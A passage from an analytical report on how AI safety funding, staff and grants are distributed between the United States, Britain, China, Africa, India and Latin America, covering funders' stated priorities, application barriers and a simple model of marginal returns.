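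According to Oladimeji, Nigerian officials regard talk of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, as abstract and Western. They respond much more readily to the fear that foreign companies will profit from Nigerian workers and data while Nigeria bears the disruption. A Nigerian group may therefore have to present its work one way to get a meeting at a ministry and another way to get a grant from a San Francisco funder.

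Distance from established networks makes this harder. Oladimeji argues that the field's fellowships, think tanks and funding developed without Nigerians and haven't adapted to include them. In their appeal, the Cape Town organisers treat the fellowship's distance from other centres as a risk that good mentors and advisers will reduce.

African groups can also be hard for each other to find. Readers of the forum post recommended other African organisations, including a centre that was new to Oladimeji, who concluded that the field was more active than it looked from outside. If someone who works on AI safety in Nigeria hadn't heard of the centre, McAleese's web search could easily have missed several others.

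Several groups run largely on unpaid work. AI Safety East Africa received more than 150 applications for its training in 2025, accepted 40 people and gave certificates to 22. Its founders paid for everything themselves, wrote that they couldn't continue doing so, and asked for between $500 and $5,000. AI Safety Nigeria says most of its activities rely on its founders' time, volunteers and donated goods or services.

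Unpaid work limits what a group can do as well as how long it lasts. A volunteer can lead a reading group on Saturdays but is unlikely to spend six months testing whether an AI model would help with a cyberattack. At the network's launch, Thigo also described two technical obstacles: few people in poorer countries have experience of trying to break AI models' safeguards, and researchers often can't afford the computing power to test a large model.

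These accounts show that the barriers exist, but not how common they are. All are in English, and many come from funding appeals, whose writers have good reason to stress what they lack. Groups that gave up have usually left no account, and those with secure funding have less reason to publish one. AI Safety South Africa won foreign grants, so being based in Africa doesn't disqualify a group. No published survey shows whether its experience or AI Safety Nigeria's is more typical.

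### Development money and AI4D

Development agencies give far more for AI in Africa than AI safety funders do, but for different purposes. The clearest example is AI4D (Artificial Intelligence for Development), a programme of the Canadian and British bodies that fund the Global Center on AI Governance. Its reported budget is more than C$100 million (about US$70 million). Neither the donors' own total nor any breakdown by region or purpose is confirmed.

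The programme supports research groups working on subjects such as health, farming, education and African languages. Much of this work isn't AI safety in either sense. For example, building an app that identifies diseased cassava plants is ordinary development work, although checking whether it gives worse advice to farmers with cheap phones is AI safety in the broad sense.

Development funders usually describe their aim as "responsible AI", which is close in meaning to the broad sense of AI safety. AI4D Collaborative, a group of these funders, defines it as AI that is ethical, inclusive, safe and sustainable, and that guards against deeper inequality and exclusion. The definition doesn't explicitly include catastrophic risk, though "safe" could cover it.

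Even a small share of AI4D would matter in a count for Africa. If its budget were US$70 million and a fifth paid for work on fairness, reliability and AI governance, that would be $14 million for AI safety in the broad sense. If 1% paid for work on catastrophic risk, that would be $700,000, slightly more than all the known awards to narrow-sense groups in Africa. The African Hub is the most likely place to find such spending, but the size of its grant is unconfirmed.

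Money for AI for development (AI4D) also seems to favour Africa over the other two regions. *Why Does AI4D Ignore Billions of People in the Global South?* (Vota, 2026) draws on research by Sophie Toupin and Roda Siad, who found that most AI4D publications concern Africa. Vota points out that India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Brazil and the Philippines together have far more people than Africa. His figure for India's population is too high, but correcting it wouldn't change the argument.

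This is evidence about attention more than about money. Vota gives no regional totals, and he uses "AI4D" for both the whole field and programmes that Canada supports. He also notes that India and Brazil have large AI programmes of their own, so donors may reasonably think African governments need outside help more. A reader of his article offered a less generous explanation, that Western institutions have more influence over policy in Africa than elsewhere.

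If Vota is right, development money and AI safety grants both reach a few African centres more readily than they reach Latin America. South Africa does particularly well, with the Global Center on AI Governance, the African Hub and AI Safety South Africa all based there. A total for Africa would not show how little goes to the Nigerian groups.

Companies give money for AI in these countries too. Balogun, in *Partnering for Nigeria's AI-powered future*, announces $2.1 million for Nigeria from Google's charitable arm, 840 times what AI Safety Nigeria was trying to raise. The money is for training people in AI and protecting them online, so probably very little of it would count as AI safety funding in the narrow sense.

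### Whether the safety agenda overlooks African harms

Many of these differences come from a dispute about which harms AI safety should cover. Orembo (2026) argues for a broader agenda in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. She works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

Orembo separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what an AI system can do, such as deceive people or help someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system and whom it affects. Her examples include a credit score that shuts informal workers out of loans and an automated welfare system that allows no appeal. A model that passes every test at a safety institute can therefore still cause serious harm in a country where nobody tested it.

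At the network's launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi, according to Digital Watch. A pregnant woman there might tell a health chatbot that her waters have broken, which means she may need to go to a clinic at once. In the local language, the phrase she would use literally means that she has thrown away water. A chatbot that relies on the literal meaning could miss the emergency, even if it answers medical questions in English very well.

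Orembo argues that a published safety report helps if journalists can investigate it, regulators can act on it and courts can award compensation, but may change nothing where those institutions are weak. Countries that can't test imported AI systems must also rely on evidence from places with different languages and laws. She wants the African Union to set up a regional safety institute, because few of Africa's 54 countries could afford the specialists on their own.

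Defenders of the narrow definition can reply that catastrophic risk is a separate problem. A model that helps someone create a dangerous virus threatens people in Nairobi as well as in London, and fixing credit scores in Kenya wouldn't reduce that threat. The two problems also require different skills. A specialist in consumer law can challenge an unfair loan decision, but probably can't judge whether a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen.

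They can add that work on catastrophic risk is itself short of money. Manifund's estimate for thirteen AI safety funders was about $566 million worldwide in 2025. If Microsoft spreads its $50 billion for the Global South evenly over five years, it will spend almost 18 times as much each year on infrastructure in those countries alone. Research is cheaper than building data centres, so the ratio doesn't show how much safety work the world needs. But it suggests that safety funders couldn't take on every harm from AI without giving up some of their current work.

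This reply is a good answer to anyone who wants to move money from catastrophic risks to everyday ones, but Orembo doesn't ask for that. She accepts that concerns about the dangers of the most capable models are legitimate. She objects that a few countries decide what "safe" means, and that other countries then import systems based on tests that didn't cover their circumstances. More money for tests of biological risk in London wouldn't solve that problem.

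The two kinds of risk also overlap more than either side's argument suggests. Suppose a model refuses to explain in English how to attack a power grid, but gives a full answer in Hausa. That is the kind of language failure Orembo describes, and anyone in the world could exploit it with translation software. Someone who tests safety controls in Swahili, as the ILINA fellow does, is therefore working on both problems. But much of Orembo's list doesn't overlap. An unfair welfare system in one country is a serious harm but not a global catastrophe, and a funder with a narrow remit would have to decide whether to leave it to others.

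A regional African institute could run both kinds of test. It would need people who know local languages, hospitals and courts, as well as specialists in cyberattacks and biology. It could study everyday harms by working with hospitals, banks and the people affected. Getting access to unreleased models would be harder, unless the African Union could require it by law, as the EU does.

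## What the pattern shows about priorities and neglect

Known awards to African groups that work on catastrophic risk from AI total less than $1 million, and there are no known awards to similar groups in India or Latin America. Funders with very different priorities could have made the same grants, so this pattern doesn't show that funders think the work matters much less in those places.

The table lists five possible explanations, with evidence that would help to separate each from the others.

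| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Funders deliberately focus on frontier states, where companies build the most capable AI | Strategy pages or budgets that put those countries first |
| Few people elsewhere apply | Low application numbers from other countries, but similar success rates |
| Funders rely on people they already know | Strangers fail more often than acquaintances with equally good proposals |
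| Legal and checking costs are too high | Eligibility rules that exclude foreign groups, or approved grants that fail before payment |
| Funders' staff live in a few cities | Funders with staff in other places give more there, even with a similar strategy |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, a foundation that wants to influence Congress hires people in Washington, who then meet more people there.

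### What funders have said about their priorities

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, explained its early policy grants in a late 2020 post, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. It wanted to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It named four kinds of work: research into how AI might develop, support for policies it had come to think helpful, training for promising people, and advice to governments and companies. None of this work has to be done in a particular country, though Open Philanthropy gave competition between great powers as an example of what it might advise on.

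Open Philanthropy's grants were concentrated in the United States and Britain. Of the 37 it listed for 2015 to 2020, 26 went to American recipients and nine to British ones, judging by where each recipient is generally known to be based. One went to the World Economic Forum in Switzerland, and one paid for scholarships with no single location. Open Philanthropy estimated that 22 of the grants were almost entirely for AI governance. At least ten of those went to think tanks and a consultancy in Washington.

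The concentration is therefore older than the recent growth in funding. Open Philanthropy wrote that its annual spending varied with how much time its staff had, and especially with which available opportunities they found. That fits a funder limited by its staff and contacts better than one that had compared countries and rejected most of them.

The post also gives a reason to be careful in unfamiliar places. Open Philanthropy often didn't know whether achieving a policy goal would do good or harm, a problem it called "sign uncertainty". In its example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. Adding a 20% chance of an equally large harm lowers the expected value to 20 units and raises the cost per unit from $25,000 to $50,000.

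Open Philanthropy was unsure whether tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk, but it funded work there anyway, including research meant to answer such questions. It could have paid for similar research in Delhi, although a California funder that can't tell whether a stricter AI law in India would help might reasonably prefer a grant closer to home.

Coefficient Giving's more recent statements are stronger evidence that its focus on the United States is deliberate. Its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (July 2026) announced a separate team for American AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run that work, renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy", and it now covers the rest of the world. The announcement gives no budget for either team, so it doesn't show how much money Coefficient intends for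 each.

Coefficient has also offered money for work on AI in poorer countries, but through a different programme. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call worth $10–30 million for research, policy and field-building on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. That is 1–3% of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026, but at least 14 times the known awards to narrow-sense groups in Africa. A count of Coefficient's AI safety grants could miss all of this money. Much of the work would probably count as AI safety only in the broad sense, if at all.

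There is good evidence of a deliberate focus on the United States in Coefficient's policy work, but not in technical research or among funders in general. Other funders' stated priorities vary, and Astralis Foundation concentrates on Europe and Asia. If Coefficient had aimed to fund safety work wherever companies build frontier AI, it would presumably also have tried to fund a good deal in China. Something else, such as the legal obstacles in both countries, would then have to explain why almost no grants there are known.

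### Applicants from 42 countries, winners from eight

The best available test of whether people elsewhere apply is the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund for alignment research. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

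Researchers in at least 34 countries therefore applied and won nothing. Luck could explain some of this, because at most 7.5% of all applications succeeded. If each country had sent one application with a 7.5% chance of success, the chance of all 34 failing would be 7%. With two applications each, it would be only 0.5%. Applications from these countries therefore probably did worse than average, unless nearly all of the countries sent only one.

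The figures don't show why they did worse. They could have been weaker or further from the fund's subject, or the assessors could have underrated teams they had never heard of. One of the five criteria in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* was whether the team had the necessary expertise and track record. That is reasonable for grants of up to £1 million, but it favours countries that already have AI safety researchers. All three of the winning projects that the institute chose to describe in its announcement are led from North America.

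A shortage of applicants is also part of the explanation. The fund accepted applications from anywhere, but received none from about 150 countries. The institute did not name the 42 countries that applications came from, so those that won no funding might be mostly in Europe or mostly in Africa. A table of applications, shortlisted proposals and awards by country would settle much of this, and the institute must already have the data.

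Unsuccessful applicants got little help to improve their next application. The UK AI Security Institute gave individual feedback only to shortlisted applicants. In February 2026 it expected to open another round that summer, but by August the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

Another fund's results suggest that good small projects are not especially scarce. The launch post *We're building grantmaking.ai* offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000, amounts a new group could realistically seek. Manifund reports that reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, but the $1 million covered only 33 of those. Manifund doesn't say where the other 58 endorsed projects were based.

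### Legal checks and who can pass them

The Alignment Project had no restriction on nationality, but its other conditions were harder for small groups to meet. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out several:

- The host organisation needed a legal registration number and had to pass checks on its finances.
- The lead applicant needed an employment contract with it for the whole grant, which ruled out most doctoral students.
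- The grant couldn't pay for training, because the institute expected teams to have the necessary skills already.
- The funders normally paid monthly in arrears, after the work was done.

Payment in arrears is an obstacle for groups without cash reserves. If a group in Nairobi wins £120,000 for a year's work, it has to find the first £10,000 for salaries and computing before any of the grant arrives. A university can do that easily, but a group that depends on volunteers probably can't unless it persuades the institute to make an exception and pay in advance.

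The rule against spending grants on training makes sense for a fund that wants research results within months. But a country with no AI safety specialists can't use such a grant to train its first ones, so another funder has to pay for that training.

These rules would exclude an informal group in Manchester just as they would one in Lagos. They affect where the money goes because most registered, well-funded safety groups are in a few countries. Groups elsewhere can still meet them. AI Safety South Africa, for example, won money from the same British institute for research on testing models.

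American philanthropy has similar checks. In a 2025 call for AI governance proposals, Open Philanthropy accepted applications from anyone but warned that law or policy might limit its awards and that it would pay only after legal checks. No funder has published how many foreign grants it approved and then abandoned during these checks. Without that count, the effect of legal checks is hard to measure anywhere except China, where the law itself is a clear barrier.

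### Networks, staff and the next wave of money

Coefficient Giving has recently moved further away from open applications. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed in January 2026, and it then decided to spend less staff time on that call and more on finding and filling gaps itself. This could help neglected countries if staff decide that, say, Brazilian AI policy is a gap. But it is likely to hurt them if staff look mainly among people they know, because someone in São Paulo whom they don't know can no longer apply through that call.

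80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes how grantmakers look for people by going to conferences, reading new work in the field, and asking colleagues and experts about applicants. The writer, a former Coefficient employee, often heard that someone wouldn't come across well on Capitol Hill. That is a fair concern about someone who will lobby Congress, but it would be a poor test for someone who plans to advise Kenya's government.

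Where funders' staff live also seems to matter. The OpenAI Foundation was advertising 15 jobs in November 2026, all in San Francisco. BlueDot Impact is building a campus there for more than 200 people and runs its five-day programme for founders in the city. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin has no stated geographic focus but has supported at least two German groups. Astralis, whose team is partly European, funds groups in Europe and Asia.

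This is weak evidence, because only a few grantees are public and Astralis chose its regions deliberately. The effect of where staff live is also hard to separate from the effect of whom they know. A fund could separate the two by moving two grantmakers to Nairobi without changing its strategy, then comparing the applications it receives and the grants it makes before and after the move.

The question is becoming more urgent because much more money may arrive soon. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37–100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies go public. Five percent of the lower figure would equal the total that Manifund expects its thirteen AI safety funders to give in 2026.

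An essay from 2026 predicts that this money will follow the old networks. Funders who need to spend quickly tend to choose established organisations and judge people by publications and institutions they recognise. They would then keep overlooking people who already do useful unpaid work in Lagos or Jakarta. The essay recommends that funders judge the work itself and send scouts to find people, as sports teams do.

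The prediction is plausible, and Coefficient's shift away from one of its open calls fits it. But the essay includes no data on grants, and new funders may have networks of their own. The OpenAI Foundation's first large round went to 208 community organisations, all in the United States and few in the AI safety field. Funders can therefore give outside the old networks and still concentrate their money in the same country.

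The essay also claims that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. It gives no source, and the same range had appeared earlier as one grantmaker's quick, low-confidence guess. Manifund's staff figures suggest the range may be too low. At Coefficient alone, 43 of the people who work on grants are on AI-focused teams, which would leave at most 17 for all other funders combined. The thirteen funders have about 140 full-time equivalents for AI safety, including some operations and communications staff. There are also dozens of part-timers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund alone has twelve recommenders and about 40 people who can approve fast grants.

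Several large funders report that they can't hire grantmakers fast enough. According to Muehlhauser, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and that money would often sit unused without the hire. Muehlhauser was trying to recruit, and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so he and 80,000 Hours both have reason to stress the shortage. Even so, the shortage helps explain why small foreign grants lose out even when nobody objects to them.

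### Two benchmarks: population and frontier AI

Whether a country's share of AI safety resources is high or low depends on the benchmark. One possible benchmark is population, because a catastrophe could harm people everywhere. Another is where companies develop frontier AI, because governments and researchers have the best chance of influencing it there.

Frontier development is harder to measure than population, so the table uses seven developers as a rough benchmark: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the United States, Google DeepMind in Britain, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance in China. The last column comes from McAleese's 2025 headcount of policy staff.

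| Place | Share of world population | Share of the seven developers | Share of policy staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 43% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 1% | 14% | 30% |
| China | 17% | 43% | 7% |
| India | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Africa | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Britain has more than 30 times as many policy staff as its population would suggest, and about twice as many as its share of developers would. The second ratio would be higher if only part of Google DeepMind were counted as British, or if the list of developers included Meta or France's Mistral. Britain's share of technical staff, at least 19%, is also higher than its share of either population or developers.

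Patents give another upper limit on Britain's share. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite figures that put China at 69.7% of AI patents and the United States at 14.2%. That leaves about 16% for all other countries, so Britain's share of patents must be well below its 30% share of policy staff. Patents are a poor guide to who builds the most capable models, as China's lead suggests, but no reasonable measure would put Britain near 30%.

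Britain's large share of AI safety staff may be justified, since its government built a testing body that gets early access to models and researchers in London also work on American policy. The share is harder to defend if those staff duplicate each other's work, which a headcount can't show.

The United States' share of policy staff is about nine times its share of population, but slightly below its share of developers. China falls short of both benchmarks, and still would if McAleese had missed half of its policy staff, or if its share of technical staff were 15%, the top of the plausible range. People who care mainly about frontier AI therefore have more reason to consider China neglected than any other place in the table. However, its state laboratories may do more AI safety work than outsiders can see.

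Whether India, Africa and Latin America are underrepresented depends on the benchmark. They have 45% of the world's people but none of the policy staff in the headcount, and adding the African groups that McAleese missed would barely raise their share. They also have none of the seven developers, so by that benchmark a share of zero is proportionate.

Okolo and Raji report that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. A benchmark based on internet users instead of population would lower Africa's share from 19% to about 10%, which is still far above its share of staff or money.

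The right benchmark depends on the work. Someone who wants OpenAI to test its models more carefully has good reason to be in San Francisco or Washington, but helping hospitals survive an AI-assisted cyberattack requires working where the hospitals are, and most are outside the United States. Both kinds of work can count as AI safety in the narrow sense, so even a funder who cares only about catastrophe can't rely entirely on the frontier benchmark.

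### What the next dollar is worth

Economists often assume that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. A simple way to write this is:

benefit = *I* × log(*R*)

Here *R* is what funders already spend in a place, and *I* combines how important the work there is with how much progress is possible. With a logarithm, every doubling of spending adds the same benefit, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million if *I* is the same.

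The value of one extra dollar is the slope of that curve, which is *I* / *R*. Suppose, for illustration, that funders spend $500 million in one region and $1 million in another. The next dollar is worth *I* / 500 million in the first region and *I* / 1 million in the second, so it is worth more in the first only if *I* is more than 500 times as large there.

Moving a larger sum lowers the threshold a little, because the small region's returns fall as its budget grows. If a funder moves $1 million from the large region to the small one, the large region loses 0.2% of its *I* and the small one gains 69% of its own. The move is worthwhile unless the large region's *I* is more than about 346 times the small region's.

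Under the formula, total benefit is highest when *I* / *R* is the same everywhere, which means dividing the money in proportion to *I* rather than equally. If work in the large region were ten times as important and tractable, it should get ten elevenths of the total, or about $455 million of the $501 million.

American organisations received $232 million from the seven large Coefficient grants placed by country above, while known awards to narrow-sense groups in Africa total about $675,000. The American sum is about 340 times the African one, or about 580 times if Resolution, which received the largest grant, is also American. Both sums cover several years. The American one leaves out thousands of smaller grants, so the true ratio is probably higher.

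Under the formula, this split of the money is optimal only if *I* is hundreds of times larger in the United States than in Africa. That isn't absurd if the aim is to influence OpenAI and Anthropic, but it seems unlikely that anyone reached the split by making that comparison. According to 80,000 Hours, people who choose AI safety grants mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. This is a good reason not to treat past spending as a ranking of countries.

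The broad definition of AI safety gives a different ratio. Adding even a fifth of the AI4D development programme's reported budget would raise the African figure to nearly $15 million. American spending would rise too, because it would include work on fairness, privacy and reliability at universities and companies. Nobody has published comparable totals for Africa and the United States.

### Where the formula breaks down

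The formula fails most obviously when spending is close to zero. One dollar achieves nothing in a country with no AI safety budget, but *I* / *R* is infinite there, so the formula ranks that dollar above any grant in California.

One fix is to add a fixed amount to *R* for work that no grant pays for, such as volunteers' time and university salaries. If that work is worth $5 million in each region, the illustrative comparison is between $505 million and $6 million. The threshold then falls about sixfold, from 500 to 84, but no one knows the right amount to add.

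Many projects also need a minimum sum before they achieve much. A group might need $300,000 a year to employ three people who can test AI models in Hausa and Yoruba. With $30,000, it could run a reading group but no tests, and ten such grants in ten countries might produce no tests either. Small sums can still pay for the training that makes a larger project possible. AI Safety Nigeria wanted $2,500, an eightieth of the smallest award in Coefficient's current call for founders of new organisations.

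There is also a limit to how much money a place can use well. If Kenya has ten people who could lead AI safety research, a sudden $50 million would mostly raise their salaries or fund people who aren't ready for the work. The best first grants there might be for training and supervision, with larger ones a few years later. The first grants can therefore achieve a lot, but further funding will achieve much less until more people gain experience.

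Funders also have limited time, which the formula leaves out. Suppose a grantmaker needs 40 hours to check either a $5 million grant in California or a $50,000 grant in Lagos. Each hour moves $125,000 in California and $1,250 in Lagos, a 100-fold difference. If spending is 500 times higher in California, the two uses of an hour are therefore equally good when *I* is only five times as large in California.

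The best argument funders have for ignoring places where each dollar would do more good may be that small grants take as much time as large ones. Regranting through a local person would save much of that time, because the funder would check one person instead of twenty projects.

Finally, the formula treats each country's benefit as separate, but some work protects people everywhere. If researchers in Berkeley find a way to stop an AI model from helping design a virus, and every developer adopts it, people in Lagos are safer too. Africa already benefits from the hundreds of millions spent elsewhere on that problem, so its *R* is higher than $675,000. The formula is much more useful for work whose effects stay local, such as preparing a country's power grid for attacks or drafting its AI law.

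### When to concentrate and when to spread

Concentration is easiest to defend for work on the models themselves. A handful of companies decide how to train and release them, and only a few governments can make those companies stop. A safeguard that works at the largest American developers protects their users in every country, so it makes sense to fund the people most likely to build it, wherever they are. Good researchers also learn faster when they work near each other, and people who expect dangerous systems soon don't think they can wait for new institutes elsewhere.

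That argument supports large sums for the United States and, as far as the law allows, for China. It also gives Britain a strong claim, because the British government has access to models, but it doesn't explain why Britain should have four times as many policy staff as China. So it supports some concentration, but not the present pattern as a whole.

Okolo and Raji argue for including more countries from the "Global Majority", their term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. Like Anthony and colleagues, they say that foreign AI systems and rules often suit these countries poorly. They add that richer countries and companies can use their technological advantage to shape the next set of rules, which further strengthens their position.

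Some countries already need specialists. By July 2025, about 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies, and Nigeria and Kenya had AI bills before their legislatures. Okolo and Raji criticise one Nigerian bill because it calls for risk assessments without dividing systems into levels of risk, and lacks the technical detail to make its principles work. A few well-trained advisers in Nigeria could help fix these problems before the bill becomes law, but another team in Washington would not.

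If several other places could also test models, the reported end of the American testing centre's published assessments would matter less to countries that relied on them. International agreements on dangerous AI would probably also be easier to reach if more governments had experts they trusted who understood the risks.

Okolo and Raji are concerned mainly with fairness and power, and they don't show that a dollar in Nigeria reduces catastrophic risk more than a dollar in California. They also point out that talented people often leave for countries with higher salaries and better equipment, so someone has to fund local jobs as well as training.

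Most funders, though, could support work in Nairobi without giving up work in Berkeley. One percent of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in 2026 would be $10 million, about 15 times the known awards to narrow-sense groups in Africa. Redirecting that amount would barely affect work in California. Finding people who can choose the projects well is harder than finding the money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives each of about 40 people a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants. Adding one person in Lagos and one in Delhi would cost no more than $1 million. If these two grantmakers published every application and rejection, other funders would learn whether good projects in those places are scarce or nobody has looked for them.
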